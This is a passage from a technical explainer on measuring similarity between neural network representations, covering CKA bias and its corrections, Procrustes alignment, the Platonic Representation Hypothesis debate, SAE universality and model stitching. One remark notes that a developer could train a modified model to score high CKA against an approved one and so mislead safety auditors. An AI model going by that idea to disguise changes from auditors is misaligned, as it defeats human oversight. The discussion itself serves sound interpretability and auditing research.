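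| 10 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.71 |

If the deleted direction was the only one that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, a probe for harmfulness would do no better than guessing on the second layer, even though the two layers have a CKA of 0.995.

With unequal variances, deleting direction k leaves a CKA of √(1 − λₖ²/Σᵢλᵢ²). In the layer with one strong direction and 99 weak ones, CKA is 0.99995 after deleting a weak direction and 0.10 after deleting the strong one. The size of the drop depends on the variance along the deleted direction, regardless of whether later layers use it. In trained networks, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*) found that CKA barely changed when they removed low-variance components from a layer, even where the removal made probes much less accurate.

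### The score expected by chance

Even unrelated layers have a CKA above zero. Suppose both layers have d units and every activation is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is a sum of n random products, one per input, and its square is n on average. The numerator of CKA adds up these squares over all d² pairs of units, so it is about d²n.

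The denominator compares each layer with itself. Each of the d units has a dot product of about n with itself, which contributes dn² in total. The pairs of different units in the same layer contribute about another d²n. The chance level is therefore

CKA ≈ d²n / (dn² + d²n) = d / (n + d)

| Independent inputs | 768 units | 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
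| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers as wide as those of Llama 3 8B could have a CKA of 0.80. The largest models tend to be the widest, so width alone can make them seem more similar to each other than small models do.

These figures are a worst case, because real layers vary much more along some directions than others. In that case, the effective number of dimensions,

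γ = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

replaces d in the formula. The layer with one strong direction and 99 weak ones has a γ of only 3.9, so its chance level with 1,000 inputs is 0.004 instead of 0.09. This lower chance level has a cost, since a layer with a small γ is also one in which a few directions determine the score.

For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images. A stable score can still be partly due to chance, as the middle row of the table shows.

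### Removing the bias

The bias comes from the diagonals of K and L. A diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so the products of diagonal entries cannot cancel. In the random example, each diagonal entry is about d, so the n products add up to about nd², which is the entire numerator expected by chance.

The usual correction, which goes back to Song and colleagues, sets the diagonals to zero. Let K and L now be the tables before centring, with zeros on their diagonals. If kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of row i in each table, and k and l are the totals, then

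H(K, L) = [ Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2) + kl / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

The second and third terms centre the data without bringing the bias back. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) divided by √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). For unrelated layers it is about 0 on average and can be slightly negative.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how much CKA's bias matters when inputs are scarce. They compared a table of random numbers that had 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. According to an approximation they cite, ordinary CKA is 0.07 for the table with 10 columns and 0.71 for the one with 250,000. Debiased CKA stayed at zero for all the tables.

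They then compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the scans were paired with the correct images than when the pairing was shuffled. Debiased CKA was zero with the shuffled pairing and slightly above zero for some brain regions with the correct one. It also reproduced a pattern known from earlier research, in which early visual regions resemble a classifier's early layers and later regions resemble its later layers. With magnetic recordings of brain activity (MEG), ordinary CKA was just as high after shuffling, and debiased CKA showed no agreement.

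Debiasing removes each input's similarity to itself, but not its similarity to near-copies. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 inputs contains 500 different inputs, each included twice. The two copies of an input have a large positive dot product off the diagonal in both tables. For unrelated layers with 768 units, debiased CKA would be about 0.43, the same as ordinary CKA on 1,000 different inputs. Neighbouring tokens from one document could cause a milder version of this effect, so it is safer to take one token from each document.

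A more general correction is the permutation test that Gröger and colleagues also use for searches over layers. Let s be the real score and τ the score that only about 5% of shuffled pairings exceed. Their calibrated score is

max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

For example, suppose two wide models have a CKA of 0.85 and a τ of 0.80, while two narrow models have a CKA of 0.55 and a τ of 0.43. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.21, so most of the difference between the raw scores came from chance. Gröger and colleagues found that, on random data, calibration removed the effect of width and gave results close to those of debiased CKA. Unlike debiasing, calibration also works for other measures of similarity and shows whether a score is statistically significant.

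### Recording too few neurons

Debiased CKA can be too low if a researcher records only some of a layer's neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that the expected score is then about

true CKA / √( (1 + (γₐ − 1)/qₐ) (1 + (γᵦ − 1)/qᵦ) )

Here qₐ and qᵦ are the numbers of neurons recorded in the two networks, and γₐ and γᵦ are the effective dimensions of the complete layers. If two layers agree perfectly and each has 300 effective dimensions, recording 200 neurons from each would give a score of only 0.40, and using more inputs would not raise it.

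This bias has a similar cause to the first. The denominator compares each layer with itself, so it includes terms that pair each recorded neuron with itself, which make it too large. The numerator compares different neurons and has no such excess. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves out the self-paired terms.

A test of the new estimator used recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. Two separate sets of electrodes in the same region of one monkey should have a CKA of 1 on average, but the ordinary and debiased scores were both far too low. The new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes. When comparing the two monkeys, it gave about 0.6 for an early visual region and about 0.3 for a late one.

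Chun and colleagues also correct a conclusion that Murphy and colleagues drew about debiased CKA. It is zero for unrelated data regardless of the number of neurons, but it still depends on that number when the data are related. In artificial networks, a researcher can usually avoid this problem by recording the whole layer, but keeping only a random subset of neurons to save memory brings it back.

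### Outliers and deliberate changes

A single unusual input can also lower CKA almost to zero. Suppose two layers are identical except that one input lies extremely far from the rest in the second layer. That input then dominates L, while K is unchanged. If the input is typical in the first layer, CKA falls towards about √γ/n as the distance grows. With 10,000 inputs and 100 effective dimensions, this limit is about 0.001. If the same input is an outlier in both layers, it dominates both tables and pushes CKA towards 1, however differently the layers represent the other 9,999 inputs. Recomputing the score without the most extreme inputs would reveal both problems.

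The result for one outlier is a special case of a theorem by Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, about moving any group of inputs together. To demonstrate the general case, they took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved one class of images further from the others, in a direction that did not affect the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered layers fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier could still sort the images in both with over 90% accuracy. A low CKA therefore does not show that two layers hold different information.

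Davari and colleagues then retrained a classifier to have a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the originals. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% when all the layers were made as similar as possible, and 85.4% when they were made as different as possible. They also produced grids of scores that looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In a network whose layers they had made more alike, they found that training had moved part of one class far away from the other images, much as in the theorem.

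Such changes may be rare in ordinary training, and Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general. They advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was produced, as with many downloaded models. This matters to safety auditors because a developer who wanted a modified model to look similar to an approved one could train it to have a high CKA.

### The claim a calibrated score supports

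A calibrated CKA above zero supports the claim that two layers arrange the tested inputs more similarly than expected from a random pairing. A high score that does not depend on a few outliers supports the stronger claim that the directions with the most variance have nearly the same geometry in both layers, up to rotation and overall scale. Neither claim is about a particular feature, so a researcher who wants to know whether both layers represent harmfulness, for example, has to test for it directly.

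As with single units, shuffling does not remove the similarity that comes from giving both networks the same inputs, which exists even without training. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained image classifier with an untrained one and one that had memorised random labels. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the patterns their units detected looked completely different and were not equally useful for classifying images. Kornblith and colleagues, using another network design, found that trained networks were much more similar to each other than to untrained ones. The amount of similarity that comes from training can therefore vary with the network and the layer.

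### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections are central to a debate about whether AI models are becoming more alike as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In their analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the models recover the common world behind them.

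Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations work well for many tasks, so training a model on more tasks leaves fewer options. They also suggest that larger models are more likely to reach the best representation. They acknowledge that this argument is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" bases its main evidence on nearest neighbours instead of CKA. For each input, one finds the k closest other inputs in each network and calculates the share that appears in both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of these shares over all inputs. If 3 of an input's 10 neighbours are the same in both networks, its share is 0.3. The chance level is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, because each neighbour in one network has that probability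 of also being among the k neighbours in the other. For 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, regardless of the layers' width.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another by this score. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models, given pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, given only the captions. Better language models were more similar to the vision models.

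Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison between pictures and captions on 204 pairs of models. They used 1,024 inputs, and the widest layers had eight times that many dimensions. At that width, the worst-case chance level for CKA is 0.89. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
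|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent convergence in global geometry came from the models' width and depth, while the agreement on neighbours was real. They also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs that are very close together, and it showed no agreement after calibration. The models seemed to match in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were. They call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

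This result weakens the original claim more than the original evidence. Huh and colleagues based their evidence on neighbours and, as Bangachev and colleagues point out, reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA. But their hypothesis is about how models measure distance, and two models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. The remaining correlation of 0.45 is also compatible with some global convergence. Gröger and colleagues say they found little evidence for it, but they don't claim to have ruled it out.

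*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that this comparison had mixed up two differences between the measures. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, You, Jang and colleagues linked the n inputs in each network into a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects them all with the least total length. The share of links common to both trees is a global measure that ignores exact distances. After calibration, it still rose with the models' capability.

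They also made both measures stricter by giving a shared link less weight if its length differed between the networks. For both neighbours and spanning trees, agreement then weakened and its trend with capability flattened. You and colleagues concluded that, at both scales, models converge much more on which inputs are related than on the distances between them. However, some of their settings were very strict. In the middle one, a 1% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.37, and a 10% difference cuts it to less than 0.0001. Agreement could therefore weaken at this setting even if the distances roughly match.

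Shi and colleagues replied in October that the overlap between spanning trees mostly repeats the overlap between single nearest neighbours. The geometry supports this, because if no two distances are equal, every tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. The spanning-tree result is therefore weaker evidence of global agreement than it first appears.

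Agreement on neighbours also depends on the set of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the collection of pictures and captions from 1,024 to about a million and found that the trend with language ability weakened. With 10 neighbours, the test changes from finding roughly the closest 1% of inputs to the closest 0.001%. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the decline to the shorter distances between neighbours. In November, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reported that the trend holds for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. Agreement between vision and language models was still far below agreement between models of the same kind.

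Even perfect agreement on neighbours would not identify a shared feature. A vision model might place two beach photographs close together because both contain sand and blue water, while a language model places their captions together because both contain the word "beach".

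## Aligning two layers with a rotation (Procrustes)

Procrustes alignment rotates one layer's activations until they are as close as possible to the other's, and the remaining distance measures how much the layers differ. Unlike CKA, it also finds which direction in one layer corresponds to which direction in the other, so the rotation can be used to transfer a probe or an SAE from one network to the other. But rotations of a wide layer are so flexible that they can align even unrelated data.

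### Finding the best rotation

Let X and Y be two layers' representation matrices for the same n inputs. Subtract each column's mean, then scale each matrix so that its squared entries add up to 1. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖², where QᵀQ = I

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the condition on Q allows only rotations and reflections. These leave lengths unchanged, so

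‖XQ − Y‖² = 2 − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The best Q makes this trace as large as possible. A singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal, like Q, and S has non-negative numbers s₁, s₂, ... on its diagonal. The trace is then tr(VᵀQᵀU S). No diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix VᵀQᵀU can exceed 1, so the maximum comes from making it the identity, which gives

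Q = UVᵀ and squared distance = 2 − 2(s₁ + s₂ + ...)

The sum of the singular values is a similarity score between 0 and 1. If one layer is narrower, adding columns of zeros to it makes the widths equal.

Rotating either layer or rescaling it as a whole leaves the score unchanged. Linear regression ignores more differences because it predicts Y from X with any linear map, so it is unaffected by invertible linear maps, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores such maps in both layers. If activations vary a hundred times less along one network's harmfulness direction than along its counterpart in another network, CCA can still give a perfect score, but Procrustes cannot. CCA therefore suits the claim that two layers hold the same information, while Procrustes suits the claim that they have the same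 geometry.

### Weak directions count for more than in CKA

Suppose Y is a copy of X with one direction deleted and no rescaling afterwards. The squared Procrustes distance is then exactly the share of X's variance that the deletion removed. With rescaling, the two similarity scores after deleting direction k are

Procrustes: √(1 − λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ)

CKA: √(1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²)

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. The scores are equal when all directions have the same variance. When the variances differ, squaring them makes the weak directions almost disappear from CKA. The table uses the layer from the previous section, which has one direction with a variance of 100 and 99 with a variance of 1.

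| Change to the layer | CKA with the original | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one weak direction | 0.99995 | 0.997 |
| Delete all 99 weak directions | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| Delete the strong direction | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Replace the 99 weak directions with unrelated ones | 0.99 | 0.50 |

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes error, but the last row shows that 0.99 may not be close enough. Procrustes is also limited, because deleting a single weak feature still barely changes its score, as the first row shows.

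### Overfitting the rotation

A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters. In 768 dimensions, that is 294,528, about half as many as an unrestricted linear map has. With 100 inputs, the rotation has to match only 76,800 numbers. Random vectors in so many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and a rotation can carry any set of perpendicular vectors of equal length onto any other.

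Random-matrix theory gives the similarity to expect by chance. If two unrelated layers each have d independent units with equal variance, their similarity on n inputs is about 1 − n/(4d) when n is at most d, and about 0.85√(d/n) when n is much larger than d.

| Independent inputs | Chance similarity, 768 units | Chance similarity, 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
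| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Equal variances are the worst case, as they are for CKA. Ten times as many inputs eventually cut the chance level tenfold for CKA, but only about threefold for Procrustes. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, proved that no general guarantee for the standard calculation can improve on this rate, so halving the error can take four times as many inputs. They also developed an estimator with much less bias but more variance.

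The permutation test described earlier also works here if the researcher fits a new rotation after every shuffle. Keeping the original rotation would leave the overfitting out of the baseline. Gröger and colleagues found that Procrustes scores, like CKA scores, rise with width when the layers are unrelated. This helps explain why calibration weakened the apparent convergence of large models on both measures.

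### Scoring on new inputs

A more direct solution is to fit the rotation on some inputs and measure the distance on others without refitting. For unrelated layers, the similarity on new inputs is close to 0 and the squared distance is close to 2. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) scores Procrustes with five-fold cross-validation, fitting the rotation on four-fifths of the inputs, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and averaging the scores over the five splits.

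Fitting the rotation on too few inputs can make similar layers look different on new inputs. Suppose one layer is an exact rotated copy of another, with 768 directions of equal variance, and a researcher fits the rotation on 100 inputs. The fit is correct within the 100 dimensions those inputs span but arbitrary in the other 668. On new inputs, the similarity would be about 0.13, although the true value is 1. With somewhat more than 768 inputs, the fit would recover the rotation exactly.

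On average, the score on the fitting inputs is too high and the score on new inputs is too low, so reporting both gives a range for the true similarity. If the two scores are far apart, the comparison needs more data. As with single units, each document should be entirely in one set or the other.

### How Procrustes compares with other measures

In 2021, Ding and colleagues tested the sensitivity and specificity of Procrustes, CKA and methods based on CCA. A similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that do not. The best of the CCA-based methods was projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity.

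Their first test of specificity used pairs of BERT language models trained from different random seeds. The PWCCA distance between layer 7 in the two models was larger than the distance from layer 7 to any other layer in the same model. CKA did best, distinguishing layer 7 from layers only three steps away. Procrustes could distinguish layers four or five steps apart.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between seeds. They also measured how accurately a probe could still predict whether a film review was positive. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion.

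| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so CKA registered the change only after most of the useful information had gone.

But some differences between seeds do affect behaviour, so a measure should not ignore all of them. Ding and colleagues therefore also calculated the rank correlation between how far apart two representations are and how much their accuracy differs.

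| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe on question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
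| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was rarely the best measure, but it was close to the best on every test except the numerical one, where every measure did badly. It averaged 0.58 over the language tests, slightly ahead of CKA (0.56) and PWCCA (0.54). It differed most clearly from CKA on deleted components, as expected from the formulas above. On image classifiers, Procrustes and CKA were practically tied. Those tests used fewer images than dimensions, which is when a rotation overfits most.

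Later work suggests that the choice of measure matters most when the networks are fairly similar. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) ranked 27 representations by Procrustes, CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between inputs in one layer with those in the other. The three rankings were similar overall, but much of the agreement came from the large gap between trained models and controls. The rankings agreed much less among the 16 trained models and hand-designed features.

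*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) describes a case in which two networks represent their inputs on the same sheet, flat in one and rolled up in the other. The two representations are very different according to Procrustes and CKA, although distances measured along the sheet are identical. The paper also reports that common measures gave high similarity between networks that had learned new features and networks that had barely changed their initial ones, although the two kinds are known to compute differently. A small Procrustes distance therefore doesn't prove that two networks share a computation.

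### SAEs that work only after a rotation

If two networks have the same geometry in different coordinates, an SAE trained on one should fail on the other until a rotation aligns them. McCann (2026) tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* on nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds and on small transformers trained to match brackets. The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* summarises the results.

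McCann trained an SAE on one model's residual stream and used it to reconstruct the activations of the other models. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse. On Pythia, the average ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative in all the later ones. After a Procrustes rotation, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. On the bracket models, the scores were negative in every internal layer before the rotation and between 0.976 and 0.990 after it.

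Overfitting probably does not explain this recovery. McCann fitted each rotation on one batch of activations and then applied the SAE to the same batch. But the Pythia data contained 65,536 tokens, and with that many independent inputs, the chance similarity in 512 dimensions is at most 0.08. Dependence between neighbouring tokens would raise this, but hardly enough to matter.

The random-noise control is a more serious problem for the claim that features are universal. McCann generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the bracket model's activations, and got an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. The post describes this as the noise reconstructing the activations better than the sibling models do. Independent noise could not do that, so the figure presumably measures how well the SAE reconstructed the noise. The noise contains no brackets and no features beyond its covariance.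 If the SAE reconstructs it almost as well as a rotated sibling's activations, good reconstruction mainly shows that the rotation lined up the directions in which the two models vary most.

A stricter control would pair the two models' principal components in order of variance and choose their signs at random. This would match the covariances about as well as any rotation can, but lose most of the correspondence between individual inputs. Only recovery beyond this control would be evidence of shared features.

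McCann also applied each latent to one Pythia model and to the rotated activations of another, then correlated the two sets of values. The average correlation was 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, compared with less than 0.08 before rotation. Between 15% and 51% of latents in each layer had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation clearly recovers a real correspondence, but even a correlation of 0.44 means that one model's values account for only 19% of the variance in the other's. McCann's conclusion that rotation explains most of the difference between the models fits the reconstruction scores better than it fits the firing of individual latents.

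The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. This is expected if each network's coordinates are arbitrary, but rotations fitted to unrelated noise would also look random, so this result is not evidence of a match.

McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and found that, without any alignment, latents had an average best decoder cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 across models. This is also hard to reconcile with random rotations, under which the best of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions should reach only about 0.18. The cosines may be high because the SAEs started from the same random weights and kept much of them. Unless the models share coordinates, these cosines are not evidence of shared features.

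### Selecting pairs before comparing them

In McCann's experiment, the inputs determined which rows to compare. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the arrangement of the latents themselves, so they first had to decide which latents corresponded.

1. They ran both models on the same text, usually 22,500 or 30,000 tokens, and paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations had the highest correlation with its own.
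2. They removed pairs that they considered unreliable.
3. They put the decoder directions of the remaining latents into two matrices, with matching latents in the same row.
4. They compared the matrices with RSA and with SVCCA, which keeps each matrix's strongest directions and then averages the correlations that CCA finds.
5. They shuffled the pairs and repeated the comparison to find the score expected from random pairing.

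For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. SVCCA doesn't change when the directions it keeps are stretched, while RSA compares the distances between latents. The evidence for a shared set of directions is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shared geometry.

Lan and colleagues filtered out most pairs, usually keeping 10% to 30%. They dropped a pair if either latent responded strongly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, if the two shared no keyword among their five strongest examples, if their correlation was below 0.1, or if several latents had the same partner. Filtering could change the result considerably. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. For two SAEs trained on the same small model, removing latents for full stops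 and padding raised it from 0.73 to 0.94.

Lan and colleagues do not expect every latent to have a counterpart, so forcing all of them into pairs would produce bad matches. They removed punctuation latents because two latents that fire on exclamation marks may carry different information about the preceding words, such as a name in one case and food in the other. They removed many-to-one matches because these collapse distinct directions in one model into a single direction in the other. As a check, they removed latents for seven randomly chosen tokens instead of punctuation, and the score stayed at 0.73, so the gain did not come simply from using fewer latents.

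The test can still be valid when pairs are selected this way, because the filters used activations and example tokens, while the score used decoder directions. The random pairings also used the same filtered latents, so if pairing were irrelevant to the decoder geometry, the real score would look like a random one. The gap between 0.70 and 0.009 is far too large to dismiss, even with only ten random pairings for those two models.

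A score of 0.70 for a fifth of the pairs is not an estimate for the whole SAE, and the excluded latents may include important ones. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only that some subspaces are similar. They also preferred one-to-one pairs partly because these usually scored higher. Choosing filters on some pairs of models and applying them unchanged to others would prevent this preference from inflating the final scores.

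Random pairing is also a weak null. Suppose half the latents in each model respond to numbers and half to names, and each group has its own region of the decoder space. Choosing each latent's partner at random from the matching group would easily beat choosing it at random from all latents. Requiring partners to share a keyword makes such a rough match likely. Shuffling partners only among latents with similar keywords would show whether the pairing captures anything finer.

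Lan and colleagues compared smaller groups of latents that share a theme. In one pair of Pythia layers, 24 pairs related to emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, while shuffling them gave 0.15. For 228 pairs related to time, the scores were 0.59 and 0.05. The chance level was higher for the smaller group, much as a rotation overfits when there are few inputs. Themed groups also scored higher than randomly selected groups of the same size, but the random groups were not made up of well-correlated pairs. Lan and colleagues leave a comparison with well-correlated groups to future work, so the high scores may come from good matching instead of the theme.

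An appendix compares SAEs on the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs on a copy whose weights, apart from the embeddings, were random. Only about 1% of pairs survived the filters, and their similarity was very low. Lan and colleagues infer that their method captures what the model computes, not just the sparse structure of text. But they trained these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, and the filters kept only about 2% to 4% of pairs even for similar SAEs on trained models. Two such SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds had an average layer-by-layer SVCCA of just 0.376, so the highest score to expect was low too. A baseline for the main results would also need two untrained networks instead of one.

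## Stitching one network onto another

A small Procrustes distance shows that two layers have similar geometry, but it doesn't show whether one network could use the other's activations. Stitching tests this by training a small map to join the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. If this hybrid performs as well as the receiver, researchers often conclude that the two layers hold similar information. But the map can also learn to produce whatever activations make the receiver give the right answers, even if the sender responds to something quite different.

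### Building the hybrid

1. Choose a layer in each network, usually at the same depth.
2. Freeze all the weights of both networks.
3. Insert a map s between the two layers, so that the hybrid computes B_late(s(A_early(x))) for an input x.
4. Train only s, usually on labelled examples of the receiver's task.
5. Measure the hybrid's accuracy on new inputs and compare it with the receiver's.

The loss of accuracy is called the stitching penalty. If the receiver scores 95% and the hybrid 93%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. Some studies instead report relative accuracy, which in this example is 93/95, or about 0.98.

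The map is usually linear, with a constant added. A layer in a convolutional image classifier has the same set of units at every position in the image, and the map applies the same matrix at each position. For 512 units, this matrix has 262,144 weights, far fewer than the roughly 11 million in ResNet-18, a common classifier.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* and called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs". Their receiver was AlexNet, which alone misclassified 43% of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Joining another network's early layers to it without a map raised the error above 99%, as one would expect if the units are in a different order. With a trained map, the error was 43% at the first convolutional layer and 50% at the fifth when the sender was also trained on ImageNet,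 and 43% and 65% when the sender was trained to recognise places. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones are more specific to the task.

### The case for stitching

CKA and Procrustes compare activations regardless of how either network uses them. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) instead asked, "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?"

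Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, argued that stitching is often a better way to compare networks than CKA. Suppose we add 1,000 units of random noise to a layer of 512 units, all with equal variance. CKA between the old layer and the new one is √(512/1,512), or 0.58, although the new layer still contains everything in the old one and a stitching map can ignore the noise. The accuracy lost by stitching is also easier to interpret than a CKA score, because a loss of 3 percentage points has a practical meaning that the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 lacks. Stitching can also show that one layer is better than another, whereas CKA can only show that they differ. For example, early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a receiving network trained on 10,000.

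Bansal and colleagues found penalties close to zero at every layer for classifiers that differed only in random seed. They also took networks whose early layers had learned without labels and stitched them into ordinary classifiers, and the penalty was at most about 5 points. For one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points. They concluded that networks trained in the same way from different seeds have "essentially equivalent internal representations".

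Csiszárik and colleagues showed that CKA and stitching can disagree widely. They stitched a network to itself, starting from a map that changed nothing, and then trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy hardly changed. Like Davari and colleagues' later experiments, this shows that CKA can fall without any loss of useful information. It also shows that the receiver can produce the same answers from very different activations.

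### How a map can succeed without shared features

Suppose the sender's layer puts the images of each of ten classes in a tight cluster, with centres m₁ to m₁₀. Let t₁ to t₁₀ be activations that make the receiver choose classes 1 to 10. If no centre is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix S satisfies

S m_c = t_c for every class c

Ten random centres in a 512-dimensional layer practically always meet this condition. If S does not spread the clusters out too much, the hybrid will classify nearly every image correctly. The argument does not depend on how the sender formed its clusters, so the hybrid could work even if one network sorts birds by plumage and the other by shape.

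This is harmless if the aim is only to build a working hybrid, as in *KLAS* (2026), which stitches networks together to better balance accuracy and efficiency. But it is a serious problem if the hybrid's accuracy is supposed to measure similarity.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs of the problem when they stitched layers at different depths. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tried every pair of layers across every ordered pair of networks. A layer from the sending network worked well with almost every layer at the same relative depth or earlier in the receiving network, though they had expected it to fit only one or two. Activations from near the end of one network could replace those near the start of another.

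They considered two explanations. Late layers may still contain most of the information in early ones, or at least the information about the class, which is all the hybrid needs. Or the map may "hack" the receiver by producing unusual activations that happen to trigger the right answers. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the map's output was from the receiver's normal activations. It was usually further away than the output of a map trained to imitate those activations. The gap was smaller than they had expected, though, and they drew no firm conclusion.

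### Stitching colour into shape

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks known to use different information. They made several versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds. In one, each digit had its own background colour; for example, every 0 was on red. In another, the colours were random and the label was the digit, which forced a network to learn shape. In a third, the digits were random and the label was the colour.

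They stitched colour-trained senders into a shape-trained receiver, using the images in which colour and digit agreed. The hybrids were more accurate than the receiver alone at all five stitching points. By the usual standard, the networks were fully compatible, even though one classified by colour and the other by shape.

The colour-trained sender might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They trained a sender on plain coloured images and stitched it into a receiver trained on greyscale digits, using only the plain images to train and test the map. The hybrids reached 100% accuracy at every stitching point, so layers trained only on shape gave the right answers with no shape in the input. The receiver scored 99.0% on its own digits, but telling ten colours apart is easier than reading digits, so the hybrids' higher score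 does not mean that their early layers are better.

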